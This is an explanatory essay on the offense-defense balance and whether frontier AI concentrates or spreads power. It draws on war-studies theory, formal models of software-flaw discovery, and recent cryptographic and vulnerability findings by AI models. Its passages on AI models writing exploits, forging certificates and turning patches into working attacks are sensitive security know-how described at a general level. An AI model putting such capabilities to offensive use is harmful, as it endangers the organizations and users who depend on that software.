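# The Offense-Defense Balance and Whether AI Concentrates or Spreads Power

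## What is the offense-defense balance, and why might it decide who holds power?

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a given goal in a given kind of conflict. The concept comes from the study of war, where political scientists use it to explain why conquest was common in some periods and rare in others. Writers on artificial intelligence now use it more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and applies it to tools that find software flaws, which help both the people who fix the flaws and those who exploit them.

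According to one argument, whether AI concentrates power depends on this balance. Suppose one state or company has more capable AI than everyone else, a gap called its frontier lead. If defense is easy, followers with adequate AI can protect themselves and power stays spread out. If attack is easy for the leader and defense is difficult for everyone else, the leader can impose outcomes on the rest.

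Suppose a country with the newest AI models uses them to search a neighbor's electricity network for software flaws, and the neighbor's own models are a year older. The leader's extra year gains it little if the older models can find and fix most of the same flaws first. But if only the newest models can find the flaws that matter, the leader can shut off the neighbor's power whenever it likes, however diligently the neighbor patches the flaws it finds.

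Leaders and followers of this kind already exist. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to get licenses before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the best AI is a privilege that the country producing it can withdraw within days, even from allies.

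A follower cut off in this way can fall back on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared such a model, the Chinese Kimi K3, with the leading closed models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the results reflect those models' raw ability rather than what customers get. The test measured only attack, so it doesn't show whether the weaker model would be good enough for defense, which the conditional depends on.

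### What the balance measures

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with the classic statement of the offense-defense balance. In 1978, Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each additional dollar an opponent spends on forces that could attack it. Sean Lynn-Jones measured the balance from the attacker's side in 1995, as the resources a state must put into offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 billion to beat a defender that has spent $1 billion, the balance is 3:1 and defense has the advantage.

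Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, imagines how an army could measure such a number. A defending commander at a US Army training center gets a fixed budget to buy weapons and troops at market prices. The attacking commander's budget rises each round until the attack succeeds in, say, 70 or 90 percent of the exercises. The balance is the ratio of the attacker's final budget to the defender's. Critics doubt that anyone can measure it for real wars.

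Who wins depends on the two sides' budgets as well as the ratio. An attack succeeds only if *A* is greater than *k* × *D*, where *A* is the attacker's budget, *D* is the defender's budget and *k* is the offense-defense balance. At 3:1, an attacker with twice the defender's budget fails and one with four times the budget succeeds. Van Evera uses the same arithmetic to show how much small changes can matter. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage, a swing in forces from 2:1 in one side's favor to 2:1 in the other's changes little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after. If attackers need only 1.5:1, the same swing reverses which side can conquer the other. A frontier lead in AI could therefore help its holder in two ways, by increasing *A* or by lowering *k* for the leader alone.

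The offense-defense balance describes what attackers and defenders get for their spending, but not whether they spend anything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that when companies neglect computer security, an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever the technology. The balance may also shift as both sides spend more, a possibility Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled in 2019.

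Jervis separated the cost question from another that people often confuse with it, which is whether it is better to strike first, given the forces both sides already own. If two air forces park their planes in the open, whichever bombs first destroys the other's planes on the ground, so striking first is a huge advantage. Yet defense could still be cheap, because concrete shelters might protect the planes for a fraction of what the bombers cost, and the two governments haven't bought them. The advantage of striking first mostly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The argument about AI and power depends on the cost ratio, which affects arms races and determines whether a follower can buy its way to safety at all.

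### Why there is no single balance

The offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's goal, so a ratio like 3:1 is meaningless unless that goal is specified. A state may find it hopeless to occupy a nuclear-armed rival, but feasible to destroy several of its cities and easy to steal its files. The balance also depends on the kind of conflict, since a technology that helps hackers doesn't necessarily help infantry.

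The offense-defense balance also depends on the pair of actors. Lynn-Jones distinguishes several versions of the concept. The simplest gives the whole international system one value at a time, set by the available technology, on the assumption that all states can in principle get new inventions and that inventions spread fairly quickly. People who worry about an AI leader assume instead that it has tools nobody else has. Such a leader would face a different ratio from the one its followers face against it or against each other. Analyzing this case requires a version like Glaser and Kaufmann's, which measures the balance between two particular states and includes factors such as geography and nationalism as well as technology.

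What counts as a successful defense also varies. A defender can discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. It can also threaten harm in return, even if it cannot stop the attack, which is deterrence by punishment. The cost ratio describes denial most directly, but a state that cannot block an attack can still be safe if its threat of punishment deters one. Lynn-Jones reports that most proponents of the theory count nuclear weapons as a huge gain for defense, because whoever conquers a state with a nuclear deterrent will probably be destroyed in turn. Nuclear weapons would count as a gain for offense if the only test were whether missiles get through.

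A leader that wants to impose outcomes usually needs compellence, the use of threats or force to make an opponent do something rather than refrain from something. A successful attack may not achieve this. Blacking out a city, for example, may not make a government change its laws, so an offense-defense ratio measured for the attack is weak evidence of whether the government will give in.

### Easy conquest, large states and war

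The idea that military technology shapes the political map is older than any of these definitions. Quincy Wright argued in *A Study of War* (1942) that strong offense tends to produce empires and fewer states, while strong defense favors local autonomy. Jack Levy reviewed this and related claims in 1984. As Lynn-Jones summarizes the reasoning, only large states survive where territory is easy to take.

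The usual illustration is the cannon. A lord behind a stone wall could defy a king for months, because an attacker without siege guns had to starve the garrison out or send infantry across the moat. Cannon made the wall much easier to overcome, but they were expensive, and kings could pay for far more of them than lords could. If every lord had owned siege guns, easier attack would have left the lords exposed to one another without making any of them subjects of the king.

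Van Evera explains how easy conquest can concentrate power. When conquest is easy, a state can more easily use what it takes in one war to win the next, so small gains can lead to dominance and small losses can prove fatal. Most of his argument is about how easy conquest raises the risk of war, through ten effects that reinforce one another. Even moderate governments are tempted to expand. Insecure ones expand to get better borders and resist their neighbors' expansion more fiercely. Surprise attacks become more advantageous, and so do preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong.

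James Fearon has objected that easy conquest should make governments more careful, since they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history have reasoned that way. His reply is fair for past leaders but weaker as a prediction about governments facing unprecedented weapons.

Van Evera tested offense-defense theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and found that the perceived balance affected the risk of war even more than the real one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) similarly warn that rival governments may take extreme preventive action if they come to believe American AI threatens their survival, whether or not the threat is technically possible.

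A shift toward offense does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war becomes likely, but the worst outcomes lie somewhere in between. How well states fare is also a separate matter from how power is divided among them, since a world with one ruler might have very few wars.

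### Who can afford attack, and who can afford defense

The cannon example suggests that knowing offense is cheap is not enough to predict who ends up with power. It also helps to know who can afford an effective attack and who can afford an effective defense. In the table below, an attack is effective if it succeeds against a target without an effective defense, and a defense is effective if it defeats such attacks.

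| | Only the leader can afford effective defense | Many can afford effective defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader can afford effective attack** | Power concentrates. Followers can neither stop the leader nor hurt it. | Power stays spread out. The leader owns weapons that nobody else has, and they mostly fail. |
| **Many can afford effective attack** | Followers are exposed to the leader and to one another. Each can do damage, and the leader alone is safe. | Power stays spread out. Many actors can attack, and most attacks fail. |

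People would say that offense dominates in both boxes of the left-hand column, because an ordinary actor cannot protect itself in either. But offense dominance concentrates power in the leader's hands by itself only in the upper box, where few actors can attack. In the lower box, a follower's neighbors can bully it as well, so the leader has no monopoly on force. The leader might still gain power there if frightened followers pay for its protection, but it has to be willing to protect them.

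The table leaves out the case where nobody can defend against attack, not even the leader. In that case, followers that can attack can also retaliate, and a leader that starts a war may not survive it. Nuclear deterrence between great powers is close to this. To dominate such rivals, a leader must therefore first build a defense that can protect it from retaliation.

### Two expectations about AI

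At one end of the debate, some people expect a short lead in AI to become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to keep the position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and lays out its steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so the leader's advantage compounds. The leader then uses that advantage to develop new weapons and defenses, which let it disable its opponents with little loss or risk to itself and stop their AI programs.

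If a leader has half the world's resources and its rivals defend together with the other half, then at a cost ratio of 3:1 the leader has a third of what it needs to overcome them. Anyone who expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage must therefore expect AI to multiply its resources many times over, or to lower the ratio sharply for the leader alone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring robot factories and economic growth of tens of percent a year, and would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. The chapter's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a US-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour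 ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or only months if progress is fast enough, could give as large a military advantage, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

The Gulf War shows that a technological gap can overturn the usual advantage of an entrenched defender. But the coalition's goal was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, not to govern Iraq, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage will be possible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

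Aschenbrenner also warns that new means of mass killing could become cheap enough for terrorists, and that North Korea or Iran might steal the most advanced models. Many actors could then attack. The same technology could therefore start in the upper left of the table and move down, depending on how well the leader guards its models and how fast the weapons get cheaper.

The opposite view is that capability and defense will spread. The closest position in Amadori and colleagues' survey is the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over much human work but won't give anyone the means to prevail over everyone else. Some who hold it still fear concentrated wealth and mass manipulation, and the doctrine does not include the claim that those behind in AI will be able to defend themselves. The argument that capability will spread rests more on the AI market. Woodward and Rogoyski cite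 a leaked 2023 Google memo, according to which the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing that would keep competitors from catching up. They think the gap between open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks is real but narrowing.

A narrowing gap between the leader and followers is good evidence that followers will have capable AI, but weaker evidence that they will be safe, because attackers can download open-weight models too. And if defending a network requires a model as good as the leader's current one, a follower that gets such a model next year is exposed until then.

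## Does a defender need the best AI, or only AI that is good enough?

A defender with last year's AI may still be safe if security requires only a fixed level of capability. Once the defender passes that threshold, the attacker's lead stops mattering. If the defender instead has to keep pace with the attacker, security depends on the ratio of their capabilities, and last year's AI may leave the defender helpless.

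Adequate play is enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe but not at chess. Anyone who learns tic-tac-toe properly can at least draw against any opponent, even a supercomputer. In chess, the world champion loses to a good program, and that program loses to a better one.

Real conflicts are harder to classify. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built a model that helps tell which of the two games a conflict resembles.

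### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The simple rule that an attack succeeds when *A* is greater than *k* × *D* treats *k* as a constant. If $3 million of offense is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They start from a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what each side invests:

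E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *S* measures how well the attack goes, and E[*S*] is its average over many tries. *S* could be the area of territory the attacker captures, the number of computers it breaks into, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. Analysts can measure *A* and *D* in dollars or in capability, such as the number of armored divisions. Capability is the better unit for analyzing a lead in frontier AI, because better AI gives its owner more capability per dollar.

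Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures of the balance. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment *D* divided by the smallest attacker investment *A* that achieves a given goal, such as capturing a province. A higher number means an easier attack. (The usual 3:1 ratio puts the attacker's investment first, so it corresponds to a ratio-for-success of one third.) Success-from-a-ratio is the success the attacker can expect if the defender invests *R* times as much as the attacker, written *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*).

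Both measures can change as *D* grows, even if the attacker's spending grows in proportion. For example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly worthless because invaders can go around it. Finishing the wall doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as a real example. France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in 1940 depended on the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

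### A model of software flaws

A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix it don't. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions. The two sides' discoveries are independent, so a flaw that one side finds is no more likely than any other for the other side to find. Nobody adds new flaws during the search. Each side finds an average of one flaw per unit of effort, until none are left.

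The attacker then finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, meaning *N* or *A*, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(*N*, *D*) and fixes them, which leaves a fraction (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N* unfixed. Since the searches are independent, the same fraction of the attacker's discoveries should still work. The expected number of zero days is therefore

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

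Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one flaw per unit of effort. If each side spends 10 units, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has already fixed about one of them, so the attacker can exploit about nine. At 50 units each, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has fixed about half of them, which leaves about 25. At 100 units each, the defender has fixed every flaw. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

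If the attacker puts in ten times the defender's effort, it gets 90 working flaws when the defender puts in 10 units, 50 when the defender puts in 50, and still none when the defender puts in 100. In each case the attacker has found every flaw, so a bigger lead would gain it nothing, and the number of working flaws depends only on how many the defender missed. At 100 units the defender has reached saturation, the point at which it has covered every route of attack.

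In other contests, only the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's matters. Economists often model conflicts with the formula *A*/(*A* + *D*), which gives the attacker's chance of winning when the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort wins 10/11 of the time, or about 91 percent, whether the defender's effort is 10 units or 10 million.

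| Defender's effort | Working flaws for an attacker with equal effort | Working flaws for an attacker with ten times the effort | Chance that an attacker with ten times the effort wins a pure ratio contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 91% |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 91% |

A follower should act differently in the two cases. In a ratio contest, doubling its effort doesn't make it safer if the leader doubles too, so it has to narrow the relative gap. In the flaw model, a follower that goes from 50 units to 100 becomes safe even if the leader goes from 500 to 1,000. Once its AI is good enough to find all of the flaws, a better model would not make it any safer.

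The threshold is demanding, though. An attacker needs 100/(100 − *D*) units of effort to expect one working flaw. That is 2 units if the defender has spent 50, 10 units if it has spent 90, and 100 units if it has spent 99. Going from 90 to 99 units therefore raises the effort the attacker needs tenfold, but a defender that stops at 90 is still exposed to an attacker with a ninth of its effort. Real systems can also have far more than 100 flaws. If a country's software has 10,000, finding 99 percent of them leaves 100. But one flaw is often not enough for an attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows.

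Defensive searching barely helps when defenders find only a small share of the flaws. A defender that finds one flaw in 100 leaves the attacker with 1 percent fewer flaws to exploit. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that real defenders were in roughly this position, because attackers were unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders were fixing. AI can give both sides better search tools, which have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automation to help attackers first and defenders later, other things being equal.

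### Which conflicts have such a threshold

Ground invasions work similarly in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. A border has multiple points where the attacker could strike. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fit at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

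Suppose a defender must cover ten points, the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point. A defender with two units can put 0.2 at each point. An attacker with two units puts one at each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. With four units on each side, only 0.8 gets through. With five each, the defender has 0.5 at each point, enough to stop the one unit the attacker can send there, so nothing gets through. An attacker with 500 units would do no better, because only ten of them would fit across the ten points.

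This defender is safe at half of the maximum density because of its local advantage, whereas the software defender has to find every flaw. The Allies faced both of the attacker's problems when they landed in Normandy in 1944. They used deception to make Germany spread its forces among many possible landing sites, but still had trouble with congestion on Sword Beach.

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from the two models to four conditions. First, fully covering a route of attack must stop attacks along it (local defense superiority). Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to fully cover every route (defensive saturation). Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker must be likely to find a route where it is well ahead of the defender (gap exploitation). Fourth, the attack as a whole must achieve something if, and only if, it gets through on at least one route (aggregative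 success). If all four hold, then as both sides invest more, attackers do better at first but eventually achieve nothing. A conflict that fails one of these conditions could still have a threshold past which further investment by both sides favors the defender.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship, which fires *D* interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

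E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If *P* is 50 percent and every surviving missile hits, a ship with one interceptor per missile takes an average of five hits from ten missiles and 50 from 100, so only the attacker gains when both sides grow in proportion. To limit the expected damage to one hit, the ship needs 64 interceptors against 16 missiles and 2,048 against 256. It has to multiply its interceptors by 32 when the attacker multiplies its missiles by 16.

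Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could protect itself with a wall of interceptors, even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and even destroy one another. Drones might work better because they can coordinate closely, hover in place and destroy several attackers one after another. A large enough defensive swarm might therefore saturate the air around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain, and guns may be a better defense against drones than other drones are. A follower whose AI is good enough to secure its software could still need to outbuild the leader in interceptors.

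### How the threshold could slip out of reach

Software companies keep adding code, and new code has new flaws. Suppose a follower has fixed all 100 flaws in a program, and an update adds 20. If the leader's AI can search the update in an hour and the follower's takes a day, the leader has most of a day to exploit the flaws it finds. The leader gets this head start again with every update. Garfinkel and Dafoe model only one round. They expect defense to have a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most flaws and outpace the programmers who add new ones.

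But the defender can also search for flaws first. A software company can have its AI check an update before release and hold the update back until the search ends. The AI can then be slower than the leader's, as long as it eventually finds every flaw.

The follower's weaker model may never find every flaw. Suppose only the newest models can detect ten of the 100 flaws. The follower then finds at most 90, however long it searches, and the leader always has ten flaws to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns to effort leave their basic pattern intact. A hard limit on what the defender can find would change that pattern, because the defender could never reach saturation. The value of a frontier lead therefore depends heavily on whether a weaker model that runs for longer can find the flaws that a stronger model finds quickly.

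A leader might also win by planning further ahead. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge consequences. Some situations contain traps, which are moves that look good unless the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose a commander reroutes supplies along a faster road. The change looks like an improvement for the next ten decisions, but on the eleventh the enemy destroys a bridge and strands the trucks. A planner would need to look at least eleven decisions ahead to see the trap. Pruet and colleagues infer that more computing power could expand a leader's options in sudden jumps instead of steadily.

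Passing one threshold may not be enough against a leader that plans further ahead. In a contest like chess, a leader that sees 20 steps ahead can set 15-step traps for a rival that sees 12. Real operations are noisier than chess, which should limit how deep a useful trap can be. If each step goes as predicted 90 percent of the time, a five-step trap works 59 percent of the time and a 15-step trap only 21 percent. A cautious defender can also keep reserves and refuse opportunities that look too good, though it will miss some real ones. Pruet and colleagues don't estimate how deep the traps in real operations are, so an advantage from deeper planning is plausible, but its size is still unknown.

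### Cryptography: a high threshold that a discovery can move

Encryption is the clearest case of a threshold that protects a weak defender from a far stronger attacker. If a cipher has no exploitable weakness, an attacker can only try keys one by one. Each extra bit of key length doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no work for the user. An attacker with ten times the computing power can therefore break keys about 3.3 bits longer, and one with a billion times the power can break keys about 30 bits longer. A user with an old laptop can offset either advantage by choosing a longer key.

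RSA is an older encryption system, still widely used, that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. Factoring is much faster than trying every key, so RSA keys have to be long. An 862-bit RSA key is only about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, according to the blog post *New RSA number factored*.

Researchers track progress by factoring published challenge numbers. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 829-bit record from 2020 took about 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took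 ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

These were engineering gains, and they hardly affect modern keys. According to an extrapolation on the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. At the speed of Weis's run, that would take about a trillion GPU-years, so a leader with a million GPUs would need a million years. A 2,048-bit key therefore protects its owner from this method, whether or not the owner has AI. People who still use 1,024-bit keys are within reach, because by the standard formula such a key is only about 30 times harder to factor than Weis's number, or roughly a year's work for a thousand GPUs.

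A new method of attack can achieve what more computing power can't. In September 2026, researchers forged RSA signatures without factoring the key. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026), the technique is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Two months later, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

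The largest shift came with HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, had found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure underlying HAWK. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the one researcher who supervised it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, which is more than any leader is likely to gain by buying more computers.

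HAWK can still be made secure after the discovery. Its larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. But efficiency was the main reason to prefer HAWK over its competitors, so it will very likely not become a standard now, according to the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

According to the same post, the attack used no new mathematics. Claude applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This leaves it unclear whether a weaker model would have been good enough. A follower's AI might have found the same attack with more time, since all the tools were public, but human experts had those tools for two years and missed it.

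The blog post also explains why some thresholds are more likely to hold than others. Public-key systems such as RSA and HAWK depend on a few mathematical problems with convenient structure, which relatively few people have studied. Ciphers such as AES, which protects most of the world's encrypted data, instead scramble a message repeatedly in deliberately messy ways. AES uses at least ten rounds of scrambling, which gives it a margin above its threshold. Claude made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, by Anthropic's estimate, but that attack is still far from practical.

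Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies are rushing to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

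A follower can benefit from discoveries like these without making them, because it doesn't need advanced AI to adopt a better standard that someone else has designed. But it has to learn that the old one is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and a government that made such a discovery itself might say nothing. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they find a method, so a message that must stay secret for 30 years needs encryption that can withstand the next 30 years of attacks.

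Defenders can prepare for discoveries they cannot foresee. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind several of the NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, says that the attack is far too slow to threaten those standards now but will probably improve. The panel recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. A follower can do all of this without frontier AI, though its systems will be somewhat less efficient.

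### When both sides' AI finds the same flaws

The flaw model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. AI could change this, because both sides may use similar AI models or even the same one. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than people do. More overlap favors defenders, because they fix any flaw that both sides find.

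In the extreme case, both sides find the easiest flaws first and work through the rest in the same order. An attacker that only matches the defender's effort gets no working flaws, however much effort both put in, so the nine and the 25 in the table both become zero. An attacker that puts in 60 units of effort against a defender's 50 gets ten working flaws instead of 30. But an attacker with ten times the defender's effort gets as many as before, because it finds every flaw in either case.

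Overlap would therefore protect a follower from its equals and from weaker attackers, such as criminals with older models, but not from a leader far ahead. It would also protect the leader from its followers, since the leader would already have fixed every flaw they could find. Only the leader could still attack anyone, so power would be more concentrated than in a world where everyone knows of a few exploitable flaws that nobody else has found.

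It's hard to know how much overlap to expect. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that once one leading lab can find such weaknesses, its closest rival soon can too. The HAWK project is a reason to expect less overlap, because one copy of a model dismissed the idea behind the attack as infeasible before another copy of the same model made it work. A defender that runs the attacker's model once could miss what the attacker found on a luckier run, so even a defender with the best AI may have to pay for many runs.

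## Has AI so far helped attackers or defenders more in cyberspace?

AI has so far helped defenders most in finding and fixing flaws in software, and attackers most in breaking into organizations that neglect basic security. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw model, defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, a flaw stays dangerous until somebody has confirmed it, written a patch and installed it on every machine that runs the software. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others.

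### One flaw from discovery to installation

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote code to exploit it. An attacker with that code could have forged the certificates that prove a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. Anthropic reported the case in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on a program that gave about 50 organizations the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable AI.

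AI speeds up the discovery of flaws for anyone who has the code. Anthropic's April announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Since wolfSSL's code is public, an attacker with an equally good model could have found its flaw too. Makers of closed software have an advantage at this step because outsiders usually have to work from the finished program.

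Faster exploit writing helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers need a working exploit while defenders can fix a flaw without one. An exploit does help defenders prove that a flaw is serious. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

The defender then has to report the flaw to the people who maintain the software, a step attackers skip. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. AI has made this step harder in one way, because maintainers now get floods of poor AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

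Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Many of the program's partners also use the model to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In November 2026, Google reported that an AI system had turned patches into exploits with no human involved, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) adds that the exploits were used in real attacks.

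The maintainers of wolfSSL have patched the flaw, but a device remains exposed until its maker puts the patch into an update and its owner installs it. AI has helped least with this last step. People who find a flaw customarily wait about 45 days after the patch before publishing details, to give users time to update. Attackers who can work out the flaw from the patch don't have to wait for those details.

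### Skill and stakes

Because so much of the work comes after discovery, two organizations with the same AI can end up with very different security. Before today's AI existed, the political scientist Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the costs of attack and defense in cyberspace depend mainly on how skillfully organizations manage complex technology, so the balance can't be judged from the technology alone. In her view, attackers succeeded mostly because defenders managed their systems badly and because attackers usually had simpler goals.

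Slayton also counted what each side stands to gain, not only what it spends. Her main example was the Stuxnet attack on Iran. She estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, which would count as an advantage for defense if only costs were compared. But both sides probably valued the outcome at about 100 times what they spent, so neither had much reason to base its decisions on cost.

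Cheaper attacks matter most when the attacker has little to gain. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 from a small company won't spend $20,000 to break in, but might well spend $200. A government trying to stop a rival's nuclear program would pay either price, and cares more about whether the attack is possible at all.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine features of cyberspace that earlier writers think favor defenders and nine that they think favor attackers.

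| Features said to favor defenders | Features said to favor attackers |
|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenses can be resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can provide local resources | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
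| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense has to be reliable |
| Attack takes time | Defense involves more bureaucracy |
| Attack risks escalation | Defenses have recurring weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenses have system-wide weaknesses |

Lohn considered how AI might change each of these, along with 48 other features of cyber conflict, and concluded that there is no single answer. Some changes are easy to predict. Defenders benefit from the time an attack takes, and AI agents that work around the clock weaken that advantage. Defenders also outnumber attackers, but that matters less if one criminal can run hundreds of agents. AI does not by itself reduce a company's bureaucracy, however.

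Lohn also distinguishes cases by who can get the AI. When a developer gives a powerful model only to selected defenders, as in Project Glasswing, faster discovery helps only them, but it helps attackers too once anyone can download an equivalent model.

### The case for attackers

Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that AI had on balance helped defenders up to 2025. In his CNAS report *Tipping the Scales* (2025), he gives three reasons why more advanced AI could reverse this.

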